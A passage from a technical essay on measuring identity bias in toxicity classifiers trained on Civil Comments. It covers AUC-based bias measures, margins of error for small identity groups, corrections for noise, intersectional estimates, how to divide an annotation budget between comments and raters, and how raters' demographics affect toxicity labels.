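For the subgroup AUC, the toxic comment at 0.75 scores higher than three of the group's four harmless comments, and the one at 0.90 scores higher than all four, which gives 7 of 8 pairs, or 0.875. For the BPSN AUC, the background's toxic comment at 0.60 scores higher than two of the same harmless comments, and the one at 0.80 scores higher than three, which gives 5 of 8, or 0.625. The BNSP AUC is 8 of 8, or 1.

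A website with a cut-off of 0.55 would make no mistakes on the background comments, but it would flag two of the four harmless comments about the group. The BPSN AUC reflects this problem. The AUC for all twelve comments together is 0.875, which looks fairly good.

Borkan and colleagues add two "average equality gaps" to detect score shifts too small to put comments in the wrong order. One compares harmless comments from the group and the background, and the other compares toxic ones. Each gap equals 0.5 minus the chance that a background comment scores higher than a group comment, so 0 means no overall shift and 0.5 means the group's comments always score higher. In the example, the gaps are 0.44 for harmless comments and 0.25 for toxic ones. None of the five measures detects a group whose scores are only more spread out, as long as the scores of toxic and harmless comments don't overlap.

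### Why the number of toxic comments matters

In the Civil Comments training data, 8% of all comments are toxic, compared with 28% of those about gay people. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that such differences would not distort, unlike the single measure that Dixon and colleagues had used. The share of toxic comments doesn't affect the expected value of an AUC, but it does affect its precision.

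Each toxic comment scores higher than some share of the harmless ones, and the AUC is the average of those shares. With ten toxic comments, it is an average of only ten numbers, however many harmless comments there are.

The Hanley-McNeil formula estimates the resulting error. If A is the AUC, T the number of toxic comments and H the number of harmless ones, then:

variance = [A(1 − A) + (T − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (H − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (T × H)

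Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ is the chance that two random toxic comments both score higher than the same harmless one, and Q₂ is the chance that one toxic comment scores higher than two harmless ones. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and the 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors either side of the AUC. Medical researchers use the formula to plan studies. For example, *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices* calculates a standard error of 0.047 for an AUC of 0.75 with 41 patients of one type and 152 of another.

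For an AUC of 0.85, Q₁ is 0.739 and Q₂ is 0.781. With 500 comments about a group, 100 of them toxic, the variance is 0.00063 and the standard error is 0.025. The margin is about ±0.05, so the true AUC could plausibly be from 0.80 to 0.90. In the next table, the total stays at 500 and the number of toxic comments changes.

| Toxic comments | Harmless comments | Margin at an AUC of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
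| 10 | 490 | ±0.15 |
| 40 | 460 | ±0.08 |
| 100 | 400 | ±0.05 |
| 250 | 250 | ±0.03 |

If a team starts with 100 toxic and 400 harmless comments, adding 400 more harmless ones cuts the margin only from 0.049 to 0.048, while adding 100 more toxic ones instead would cut it to 0.036.

If a fifth of the comments are toxic, a margin of ±0.10 requires about 120 comments, ±0.05 about 480, and ±0.02 about 3,000. Halving the margin takes about four times as many comments. A better classifier needs fewer comments for the same margin. At an AUC of 0.95, 500 comments, a fifth of them toxic, give a margin of ±0.03.

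The formula assumes a typical shape for the distribution of scores. A team that has the individual scores can instead use DeLong's method, which measures how much they vary. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares the two methods on forty data sets from drug research and finds that they agree very closely. The two largest disagreements were for data sets with only 8 and 16 positive examples, so neither method can be trusted much for a group with a dozen toxic comments.

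### Cut-offs of 100 and 500 comments

Researchers usually leave out small groups. In their separate results for short comments (fewer than 100 characters), Borkan and colleagues showed only identities with more than 100 such comments. Google's *Hands-on Tutorial* (2019) for the same data requires at least 100 test comments of any length for each identity "to minimize noise". For a group with 100 comments, 20 of them toxic, an AUC of 0.85 has a margin of error of ±0.11. A sample of that size is enough to detect a very bad failure but not to rank the groups.

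Kaggle set a higher minimum for the competition. Its description of the data, reposted in *P3 ConversationsToxicityDetection*, says that an identity counts towards the score only if it has more than 500 examples in the two parts of the test set combined. Nine of the 24 identities passed. The grading code in mlebench, OpenAI's collection of Kaggle contests for testing AI agents, lists them:

- male
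- female
- homosexual, gay or lesbian
- Christian
- Jewish
- Muslim
- Black
- white
- psychiatric or mental illness

The other 15 identities include transgender, bisexual, Hindu, Buddhist, Asian, Latino and physical disability. Borkan and colleagues had used a lower minimum, which kept Asian, Latino and atheist. According to Vasserman, more than 3,000 teams took part in the competition. Comments about transgender people counted only as part of larger sets, such as the background for the nine identities, so a team could have made its classifier worse on them without lowering its score much.

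A minimum number of toxic comments would have been a better rule for the subgroup AUC. A group with 600 comments, 12 of them toxic, would meet Kaggle's minimum, while a group with 400 comments, half of them toxic, would not, even though its AUC would be much more precise.

The way Kaggle combined the results gives another reason to exclude small groups. For each of the three measures, the contest averaged the nine identities with a formula that gives extra weight to low values:

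combined value = (average of AUC⁻⁵)^(−1/5)

If eight identities have an AUC of 0.90 and one has 0.60, the ordinary average is 0.87 but this formula gives 0.81. The final score is the mean of the three combined values and the overall AUC. The formula effectively penalizes a classifier that fails one group, but it also penalizes one whose AUC for a small group is low by chance.

The mlebench code also rounds every prediction to 0 or 1 before calculating the AUCs, which discards most of the ranking. In the twelve-comment example, the subgroup AUC would fall from 0.875 to 0.625. Scores from this code therefore depend on a cut-off of 0.5, although Borkan and colleagues designed their measures to avoid depending on a cut-off. The scores are also not comparable with AUCs calculated from unrounded predictions.

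### Estimated precision for five identities

Borkan and colleagues report counts and toxicity rates for five identities in the training data. According to Hugging Face's counts, the two parts of the test set have 194,640 comments in total, 10.8% as many as the training set. The last three columns of the table are based on 10.8% of each training count and an assumed AUC of 0.85.

| Identity | Training comments | Toxic | Estimated test comments | Of which toxic | Margin for subgroup AUC |
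|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 53,429 | 13.7% | 5,760 | 790 | ±0.02 |
| Male | 44,484 | 15.0% | 4,800 | 720 | ±0.02 |
| Homosexual, gay or lesbian | 10,997 | 28.4% | 1,190 | 340 | ±0.03 |
| Transgender | 2,499 | 21.3% | 270 | 57 | ±0.07 |
| Heterosexual | 1,291 | 22.8% | 140 | 32 | ±0.09 |

These are estimates, because the real test set may have somewhat more or fewer comments about each group. They are consistent with Kaggle's list, which includes the first three identities and leaves out the last two. The margins cover only chance differences in which comments are sampled, not wrong identity labels, which add errors that a bigger sample doesn't remove.

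By this estimate, the difference between a classifier's subgroup AUCs for gay and transgender people has a margin of error of about ±0.07, so a classifier with measured AUCs of 0.85 and 0.79 might perform equally well for both groups.

The BPSN AUC can be measured more precisely than the BNSP AUC because its toxic comments come from the background, which has about 15,000 of them. For transgender people, its margin is about ±0.02, compared with ±0.06 for the BNSP AUC, which relies on the 57 toxic comments about the group. The exact ratio depends on the formula's assumption about the scores, but harmless comments outnumber toxic ones in all five groups. A test set may therefore be large enough to show whether a classifier raises false alarms about transgender people, even if it is too small to show whether the classifier misses abuse of them. Kaggle's rule excluded the group from all three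 measures.

Developers often test whether a new version of a classifier is better than the old one. This takes fewer comments than comparing two groups, because both versions score the same comments and so share much of the same sampling error. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculate sample sizes for comparing two medical tests given to the same patients in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. If the first test has an AUC of 0.80, a study needs between 36 and 142 patients with the disease, and as many without it, to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of 0.10. For an improvement of 0.02, it needs between 909 and 3,709 of each. The lower figures apply when the two tests give continuous scores that are strongly correlated.

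The estimated 340 toxic comments about gay people would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.10 but too few to detect one of 0.02. The 57 about transgender people would be enough to detect an improvement of 0.10 only under the more favourable assumptions.

### Why small groups make disparities look larger

If a classifier had a true subgroup AUC of exactly 0.85 for gay, transgender and heterosexual people, the measured values would still differ by chance. With the estimated test set, the highest and lowest of the three would be about 0.055 apart on average, and the lowest would usually be for one of the two smaller groups.

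Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this happens with all the common ways of summarising differences between groups, including the gap between best and worst and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, they derive the size of the exaggeration:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

In the example, the true variance is 0 and the average squared standard error is 0.0011. The measured AUCs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.033 even though the classifier treats all three groups equally.

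Lum and colleagues also simulated 5,000 people divided evenly into 5 to 150 groups. The exaggeration grew with the number of groups because each group became smaller. An identity scheme with many narrow labels will therefore tend to make a classifier look more biased than a scheme with a few broad ones. Developers who act on a false disparity may retrain the classifier and make it less accurate for everyone.

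The remedy is to subtract the average squared standard error from the measured variance. If the three AUCs had a variance of 0.0025, the correction would leave about 0.0014, and the standard deviation would fall from 0.05 to 0.037. If the corrected variance is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

Calculating a margin of error for the corrected figure is harder. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original data, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the result varies. But the original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and each new sample adds more. In simulations with 100 groups and no true differences, the bootstrap's 95% intervals never contained the true variance, whether or not Lum and colleagues had made the simple correction. When they also subtracted the noise from resampling, the intervals contained it more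 than 99% of the time. When the groups did differ, these intervals contained the true variance 93–95% of the time.

Lum and colleagues then tested a classifier that predicts people's incomes. Without the correction, it seemed to recognise high earners clearly more often in some races and age groups than in others. With the correction, the data were consistent with no difference.

This doesn't rule out the bootstrap for a single group's score. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), which compares identity groups in hate-speech data, recommends using bootstrap intervals for small groups and interpreting them cautiously. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that these intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. If a group has only three toxic comments, the bootstrap can only resample those three.

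Another approach is to count only the part of a gap that chance can't explain. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) calls this the "significant excess" and defines it as the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. If a classifier's false-positive rate is 20 percentage points higher for one group, with an interval from 4 to 36 points, the excess is 4 points. If the interval includes zero, such as one from −5 to 45 points, the excess is zero.

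This prevents false alarms but can hide real harm. A zero for a group with ten comments means only that there is too little data to tell whether a gap exists, but it looks the same as a zero for a group with 10,000 comments and no gap. The proposed summary also averages the excess over all groups, so adding tiny groups to a test will usually make the classifier look fairer. Anyone who uses this measure should report small groups as unresolved and leave their zeros out of the average.

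### Combinations of identities

A dataset can have enough examples of each identity but too few of their combinations. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, 8 have fewer than 10 patients.

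The same thing happens with comments. If 5% of the estimated 270 test comments about transgender people also mention Black people, that leaves about 13 comments, perhaps 3 of them toxic. At an AUC of 0.85, the margin would be ±0.30, which would make the result almost useless.

A strict minimum sample size would remove most combinations of groups. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) required at least 100 samples for each combination in census data on incomes, and the resulting table was very sparse.

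### Borrowing information from other groups

A statistical model can use data on other groups to improve the estimate for a small one. The simplest version pulls each group's result towards the average, and pulls small groups the most. *MESD* (2026) uses this formula to compare how stable a model's explanations are for different groups:

adjusted result = w × group's result + (1 − w) × average result

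w = n / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of examples in the group, and the researcher chooses λ to set how strongly the group's rate is pulled toward the average. Suppose λ is 80 and the average false-positive rate is 10%. If a group has 20 harmless comments and a measured rate of 30%, the measured rate gets a weight of 0.2, so the adjusted rate is 14%. A group with 2,000 harmless comments and the same measured rate has an adjusted rate of 29%.

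The adjustment assumes that a small group is probably like the others until there is good evidence that it isn't. Across many groups, this should reduce the average error. But a researcher may be running the test because they suspect the classifier does worst on rarely mentioned groups, and the adjustment makes those groups look more like the others.

Herlihy and colleagues use a regression model that borrows from related groups instead of from everyone. In simplified form, for comments about Black women, it would be:

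performance = baseline + effect of "Black" + effect of "female" + effect specific to the combination

The model estimates the first three terms from many comments, including those about Black men and white women. It penalises large effects, so the last term stays close to zero unless the data strongly support a larger effect. With enough comments about Black women, the estimate approaches the result measured for that group alone.

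Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes data, speech recognition, and partly simulated data. The method was considerably more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for small groups. It also beat an earlier statistical model designed for the same purpose.

The main assumption is that a combination behaves roughly like the sum of its parts, which is questionable for identity. Herlihy and colleagues note that Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" for discrimination against Black women that race or gender alone can't explain. If a classifier misreads an insult used only against Black women, and the test set has six comments containing it, the statistical model will probably count most of the errors as chance.

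The model also suits comments less well than patients, because each patient belongs to exactly one combination of race, gender and age, whereas a comment can mention several races, and the labels don't show which identities belong to the same person. Pooling still seems better than dropping small groups, as long as the researcher also reports the raw counts and doesn't treat the adjusted result as proof that a group is safe.

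### Template sentences

Templates avoid the shortage of examples because a computer can insert any identity into them, including "Black transgender woman" as easily as "woman". The 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic, cover 50 identity terms, or about 1,540 sentences per term. Vasserman's example of a toxic sentence is "I hate" followed by an identity.

The margin for a subgroup AUC of 0.85 would be about ±0.02 if the 1,540 sentences were independent, but many differ by only a word or two, and a classifier that misclassifies one will probably misclassify its near-copies. Adding sentences from the same templates makes the result more precise for those templates, but no more representative of how people write.

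Borkan and colleagues used the templates and the real comments to compare two versions of Perspective. Jigsaw had built the later one with extra harmless text about certain identities. Both are now only of historical interest, but the comparison shows how far the two kinds of test can diverge. On the templates, the BPSN AUC improved greatly for the worst-affected terms:

| Term | Early version | Later version |
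|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The average equality gap for harmless sentences fell only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45 for "homosexual" and from 0.48 to 0.47 for "gay". Harmless sentences with these words still scored higher than nearly all other harmless sentences, though they outscored fewer toxic sentences than before.

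On real comments of all lengths, results changed much less between the versions, and Vasserman calls them "mixed" in the slides. Results on short comments improved for most identities, but not for comments about Black and Asian people. Jigsaw had added no harmless text for these two groups, and it had aimed most of the extra text at short comments, where the imbalance was worst. The templates are also short and use the kind of explicit identity words that Jigsaw's fix targeted, so they were bound to show the fix at its best.

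More realistic artificial data may narrow this difference. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* trains a model to generate test examples that resemble the real ones. For combinations of groups in the income data, this gave performance estimates closer to the truth than the real test data alone. Realistic comments about a rarely mentioned group are much harder to generate than income records, which have a fixed set of columns. The generator would have to learn how people write about the group from the same few comments that made the test set too small.

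## Splitting a fixed budget between comments, raters and identities

Jigsaw collected an average of 6.4 identity ratings per comment. At three ratings per comment, the same 2,597,365 ratings would have covered about 866,000 comments instead of 405,000. Whether that would have been a better use of the money depends on how many more mistakes the labels would have contained.

Three equations describe the choice:

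R = N × K

B = w × R × (r + a × Q)

E = N × f × s

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | comments that go to identity raters |
| K | raters per comment |
| R | total ratings |
| B | budget |
| w | pay per second |
| r | seconds to read a comment |
| a | seconds to answer one identity question |
| Q | number of identity questions |
| f | share of comments that mention a given identity |
| s | chance that the final label catches a mention |
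| E | usable examples of that identity |

Suppose a comment takes 10 seconds to read and each of the five questions takes 4 seconds, so one rating takes 30 seconds. At $12 an hour, Jigsaw's identity ratings would have cost about $260,000. (The times and the wage are invented.)

The next table shows three ways to divide those ratings. Its figures assume that 13% of comments mention women and 0.6% mention transgender people, close to the labelled shares in the training data. They also assume that each rater catches 80% of mentions and wrongly marks 1% of other comments, independently of other raters, and that the majority vote decides each label. In the last column, some comments have five raters and others have seven.

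| | 1 rater | 3 raters | 6.4 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 2,597,000 | 866,000 | 405,000 |
| Mentions missed | 20% | 10% | 4% |
| Women: correct labels | 270,000 | 101,000 | 50,500 |
| Women: false labels | 22,600 | 220 | 1 |
| Women: share of labels that are right | 92% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| Transgender: correct labels | 12,500 | 4,700 | 2,300 |
| Transgender: false labels | 25,800 | 260 | 1 |
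| Transgender: share of labels that are right | 33% | 95% | over 99.9% |

One rater per comment would be good enough for labelling women but useless for transgender people. The archive's size also limits this option, since it has only 2 million comments. Three raters per comment look better than 6.4 for both groups, because they give twice as many examples, which cuts the margin of error by about 30%, and 95% of the rarer labels are still right.

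The last column is too optimistic, because voting can't remove mistakes that raters share. Shared mistakes make all the labels worse, but they also weaken the case for paying for more than three raters.

### The supply of mentions

The table assumes that the extra 461,000 comments would mention transgender people as often as the first 405,000 did. They would probably do so less often, because Jigsaw had already used word matching and models to pick out likely mentions.

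Suppose only 0.2% of the 1.8 million training comments mention transgender people, or about 3,600. The identity raters have already seen about 2,400 of these. The other 1.4 million comments contain only about 1,200, so labelling a random 461,000 of them would add fewer than 400. With three raters per comment, the number of correct labels would rise from 2,300 to about 2,500, instead of 4,700. If 8% of all training comments mention women, the same calculation gives a 47% increase for women, for whom there are already plenty of examples.

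Jigsaw could have had more identity-labelled test examples without buying more ratings. According to TensorFlow, 405,130 of the comments with identity labels are in the training set, 21,293 in the validation set and 21,577 in the test set. Borkan and colleagues created the data to evaluate unintended bias, yet more than 90% of these comments are for training. If half were in the validation and test sets, those two sets would have about 1,400 comments about transgender people instead of about 270, and the margin for the subgroup AUC would fall from about ±0.07 to ±0.03. The training set would lose about 181,000 comments, a tenth of its total, and developers who use identity labels during training would have fewer labels to use.

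### What a finer category costs

If the team adds a sixth question to divide "transgender" into trans women, trans men and unspecified, each rating takes 34 seconds instead of 30. The same budget then covers 764,000 comments with three raters each, which leaves every other identity with 12% fewer examples.

The transgender labels lose more because raters must also pick the right option. If they do so for 85% of the mentions they notice, each rater's chance of answering correctly falls from 80% to 68%, and the majority's from 90% to 76%. The number of correct labels falls from 4,700 to about 3,500, spread over three groups. A group with a fifth of the mentions gets about 700, before allowing for the limited supply.

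If the team keeps each rater's answers, it can still recover the broad label where raters disagree about the narrow one.

### More comments or more raters?

Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that a single rater per comment is best for one common purpose, finding out which of two yes-or-no classifiers is more accurate. They give the test labels in Jigsaw's Kaggle competition as an example of the usual practice of combining several raters' answers.

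If each label is right with probability q, the measured gap in accuracy between the classifiers shrinks on average to 2q − 1 times the true gap. With q at 0.8, that is 60% of the true gap. A majority of three raters is right about 90% of the time, which raises the measured gap to 79% of the true gap, 1.32 times its size with one rater. Spreading the same number of ratings over three times as many comments, with one rater each, reduces random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. The gain from using three raters never exceeds 1.5 for any value of q, so labelling more comments is the better use of the budget.

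That comparison is only a rough guide. The full proof shows that a single label is best for sufficiently large budgets, and a numerical search over nearly five billion settings with smaller budgets found the same in every case.

The result assumes that raters are right more often than not on every comment, which is false for the coded slur that only 40% recognise. It can also fail if labelling errors favour the worse classifier. Dorner and Hardt make further exceptions for teams that need a precise estimate of one classifier's error rate and for cases where unlabelled items are expensive. Comments about rare identities are expensive because a team must search for them. The theorem therefore supports collecting fewer toxicity ratings on common kinds of comment, but not trusting one rater to decide which comments mention transgender people.

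#### When the measure includes disagreement

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, asked the same question for measures that take account of disagreement among raters. Their simulation creates human answers and two artificial models. Model A answers just as the humans do, with the same probabilities for each item. Model B's probabilities are a mixture:

B's probabilities = (1 − ε) × human probabilities + ε × random noise

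A is better by design, so a good test should detect the difference. The researchers tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item, and repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each setting.

The simulation was fitted to five sets of real answers. The first is the toxicity data from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, which covers 107,620 comments. The second, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. The third, D3code, has 4,554 items that people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two are answers to questions about 2,000 tweets on jobs.

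The next table compares two measures with ε at 0.3. Accuracy uses only the most common answer on each item, while total variation compares all the answers. For example, if 70% of human answers and 50% of a model's answers call a comment toxic, the total variation distance is 0.4, which is 0.2 for "toxic" plus 0.2 for "not toxic". Each cell shows the smallest budget that gave a statistically significant result, and the split that gave the clearest result.

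| Data | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 ratings: 2,500 items, 1 rater each | 1,000 ratings: about 8 items, 120 raters each |
| DICES | 1,000 ratings: 1,000 items, 1 rater each | 500 ratings: about 6 items, 80 raters each |
| D3code | 2,500 ratings: 1,250 items, 2 raters each | 1,000 ratings: about 7 items, 140 raters each |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 ratings: 250 items, 1 rater each | 250 ratings: about 6 items, 40 raters each |
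| Jobs, question 3 | 500 ratings: 5 items, 100 raters each | 250 ratings: 1 item, 240 raters |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to check a model against the majority vote and more raters to capture the range of opinion. They also say that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. That advice fits results measured by total variation, but when the measure was accuracy, one or two raters per item were best on four of the five data sets.

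I doubt anyone should test a toxicity classifier on eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because model B has the same kind of fault on every item, but a real classifier may fail only on comments about gay people. The simulation's confidence intervals also support a less extreme split. For total variation, they were narrowest with five to eight raters on four data sets and with one rater on the fifth.

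The simulated models also give as many answers per item as there are raters, while a classifier like Perspective gives one fixed score. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not cover models with such scores, try other types of noise, or check the results by collecting new ratings.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found a similar split for ratings on a scale, such as "slightly toxic" to "extremely toxic". When they measured the average distance between the models' and the humans' mean ratings, they needed at least 25 raters per item to get a significant result with 1,000 items. When they counted the items on which each model was closer to the humans, adding items helped more than adding raters. A small change in an item's average rating always changes the distance but rarely changes which model is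 closer.

Both simulations treat answers to different comments as independent, although the same person usually rates many comments. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, instead resampled real answers. In the toxicity data, the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the resampling kept these batches together, the budget needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 ratings, although one rater per comment was still best. For the average difference between the models' and the humans' answers, the budget rose from 500 to 1,000 ratings, and the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

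Civil Comments identity raters judged an average of 566 comments each. A team that uses few raters per comment should therefore spread the work over many people.

The best split for toxicity may also be wrong for identity, because identity mentions are usually less debatable. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) reports rater agreement (alpha) of only 0.27 for the toxicity data and 0.24 for DICES. I would use three raters for identity and one to three for a yes-or-no toxicity label, and pay for ten or more only on a subset of comments where the range of opinion matters.

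### Labels for training

Research on training data also tends to favour more items, but less consistently. Dorner and Hardt cite a 2008 study by Sheng and colleagues in which repeated labels helped some decision-tree classifiers when the labels were very noisy. In 2014, Lin and colleagues found that the benefit depended on the subject and on the classifier's settings. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found that single labels on more examples worked better for language models when the label errors were realistic.

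The best split also depends on the size of the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compares good labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10, averaging results over five yes-or-no tasks. With $64 or less, it was best to buy only weak labels. From $256 to just under $1,024, a mixture worked best, and above that it was best to buy only good labels. The dollar amounts are arbitrary and the tasks weren't about toxicity, but the pattern makes sense, because a small team needs enough examples for the model to learn the task, while a team that can afford enough good labels gains little from adding weak ones.

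A team could therefore buy single toxicity labels for its training comments and use more raters for the identity labels in its test set.

### Asking only when it seems worthwhile

Raters could first say whether a comment mentions a group, and answer the five detailed questions only if they say it does. With the times assumed earlier, the first question takes 14 seconds including reading. If a quarter of comments go on to the detailed questions, the average time is 19 seconds instead of 30, and the budget covers 58% more comments.

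Most of the identity mentions that raters miss at this stage will probably be indirect, and missing them can make a classifier look more biased than it is. Raters paid per comment also have an incentive to answer "no", which saves them five questions. Paying by time would remove that incentive.

*ACT as Human* (2025) tested a related scheme in which a language model chose which labels people should check. The mistakes it missed slightly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the data. Checking 10% more than the ideal number of labels nearly eliminated this loss in four of six data sets. An identity scheme could similarly ask the detailed questions about a random 5% of the comments marked "no" on the first question, which would also show how many mentions that question misses.

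Another way to save ratings is to start with two raters and add a third only if they disagree. The majority label is the same as if all three had answered, because a third rater can't overturn two who agree. In the example, the transgender label alone would need an average of 2.02 raters per comment. But with 24 labels and a 1% chance of a false mark on each, two raters would disagree about at least one label on 38% of comments, even if the comments mentioned none of the identities. The average would then be about 2.4 raters per comment, unless the third rater answered only the disputed question.

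This method distorts fractional labels because rating stops when the first two raters both answer "no". If 10% of all potential raters would mark an identity, the average fraction is 0.076 rather than 0.10. If the first two raters both miss a coded reference, no other rater checks the comment for it.

More flexible schemes keep adding raters until a statistical model assigns the label a high enough probability of being correct. In *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget*, a 2024 study of image labelling, simulated labellers using this approach covered about 23% to 50% more images on the same budget. The gain for comments could be smaller, since adding raters won't settle some disagreements about toxicity.

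A team can also stop asking about an identity once it has enough examples. If 13% of comments mention women, it would find 500 such comments after labelling about 3,800, but finding 500 that mention transgender people would take about 83,000. Jigsaw's form lists both groups as options in the same gender question, so the team couldn't drop the question until it had enough examples of the rarer group. If it removed only the "female" option, later comments about women would look like background comments, and it would lose examples that mention both groups.

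Stopping at a target number of mentions also slightly overstates how common the identity is, because the count always ends on a mention. The error is about 11% for a target of 10 but only 0.2% for a target of 500. The order of the comments matters more. Obvious mentions will fill the quota if raters start with the comments that a model scored highest, and comments about one month's news may fill it if they work by date. Shuffling the comments first prevents both problems.

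### What raters have to read

A budget in dollars does not measure how much abuse the raters have to read. Marchiori Manerba and colleagues found that Jigsaw's toxicity raters judged an average of almost 1,800 comments each. If 8% of those comments were toxic, the average rater read about 140 toxic comments.

These figures measure exposure, not psychological harm, and some raters will have read far more than the average. Goyal and colleagues limited the share of high-scoring comments in their sample because of the risk of harm.

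Using fewer raters per comment doesn't reduce raters' total exposure to toxic comments if the team spends the savings on more comments. Seeking out comments about frequently attacked groups can increase it. An identity rater with 566 randomly chosen comments would read about 45 toxic ones. If all 566 mentioned gay people, the rater would read about 160 toxic ones, since 28% of comments mentioning gay people are toxic.

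Limiting how many toxic comments each person reads spreads the burden. With a limit of 50, Jigsaw's toxicity ratings would have needed about 25,000 raters instead of 8,899. A ten-question entry test for each rater would add only about 250,000 answers to almost 16 million ratings, so recruiting raters would probably be harder than testing them.

On a fixed budget, raising pay from $12 to $18 an hour cuts the number of ratings by a third. A team could avoid this by paying a low fixed price per comment, but raters would then have to rush to earn a reasonable wage. At 10 cents per comment, someone who takes 30 seconds earns $12 an hour and someone who takes 15 seconds earns $24. The faster rater will probably miss more of the indirect mentions that the team is paying people to find.

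## Who the raters are and how it changes the labels

Pay and speed affect how carefully people rate, but careful raters may still disagree because of who they are. Users of a data set often can't check for this effect. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 hate speech data sets and found that 78 include no information about the raters' demographics. Of the rest, 33 include age and 33 include gender, but only 6 include sexual orientation and 3 include political leanings.

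If 5% of raters belong to a group, a comment with four randomly chosen raters has an 81% chance of having no rater from that group. Most comments in Civil Comments have four raters, so people outside a small group probably decided most of the toxicity labels on comments about that group. Whether this changes the labels depends on how differently the group's members would have answered.

### Three pools rate the same comments

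Goyal and colleagues tested this with three pools of English-speaking Americans aged 18 to 35. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool included neither group. People who were both African American and LGBTQ went into only one pool. A recruitment company screened candidates with 50 questions, required at least 75% accuracy, and chose the highest scorers.

All three pools rated the same 25,500 comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Each pool gave every comment five ratings, for a total of 382,500. The toxicity scale ran from −2 ("very toxic") to 1 ("not toxic"). The African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on 12.4% of comments, and the LGBTQ pool's did so on 12.5%. About 71% of these comments mentioned an identity, compared with about 50% of the comments on which the averages were equal.

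The disagreements went in both directions. All the LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters rated as toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour. None of the LGBTQ raters objected to "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family", but 80% of the control raters did.

Chance could explain much of the 12%, because five raters is a small group. Suppose half of all potential raters would call a comment toxic and half would call it not toxic, whatever their identity. Two random groups of five would differ by at least a point 11% of the time. If only a fifth of potential raters would call it toxic, the groups would differ that much 4% of the time. Comments about identity are probably more contested than most, so two random groups would disagree about them more often. A better test would compare the 12% with how often two groups of five from the same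 pool disagree.

The 71% share among disputed comments is also only slightly higher than the share in the whole sample, since two-thirds of the sampled comments were chosen because they seemed to mention African American or LGBTQ people.

Goyal and colleagues also used a regression to compare the pools' ratings across all comments. In the table, a figure below 1 means the control pool had lower odds of seeing the problem than the specialised pool.

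| Judgement | Control against LGBTQ pool | Control against African American pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.957 | 0.986 (not significant) |
| Identity attack | 0.905 | 0.942 |
| Insult | 0.930 | 1.066 |
| Profanity | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| Threat | 0.820 | 0.714 |

Most of these differences are tiny. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, an odds ratio of 0.957 means the control pool would have called 9.6% toxic. With so many ratings, even a gap that small is statistically significant. The regression also doesn't adjust for each rater's strictness, so a few harsh raters in one pool could have produced some of the differences.

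Averaging over all comments also hides disagreements that cancel out. Among comments on which the control and African American pools disagreed strongly, Goyal and colleagues report that the control pool rated 7.2% as toxic and the African American pool 4.5%, probably as shares of the whole sample. If two averages on this scale are a point apart, one must be zero or lower, so nearly every such comment should count as toxic for at least one pool. On that reading, the control pool was stricter in roughly three out of five strong disagreements.

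The choice of rater pool also affected classifiers. Goyal and colleagues trained one on each pool's ratings and measured the BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless comments about a group get toxicity scores that are too high. The classifier trained on LGBTQ ratings did better than the control classifier for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The one trained on African American ratings did better than the control for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer". Recruiting raters from one group therefore doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work better for another group.

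On the ordinary Civil Comments test set, the overall AUC was 0.869 for the LGBTQ classifier, 0.903 for the control classifier and 0.914 for the African American classifier. The LGBTQ classifier's lower score may mean that it is worse, or that it learned views not shared by Jigsaw's original raters, whose labels count as correct in this test.

### Traits, experiences and beliefs

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found larger differences in a survey of 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit or 4chan, and five people rated each comment. The researchers calculated how each trait changed the odds of calling a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant.

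| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
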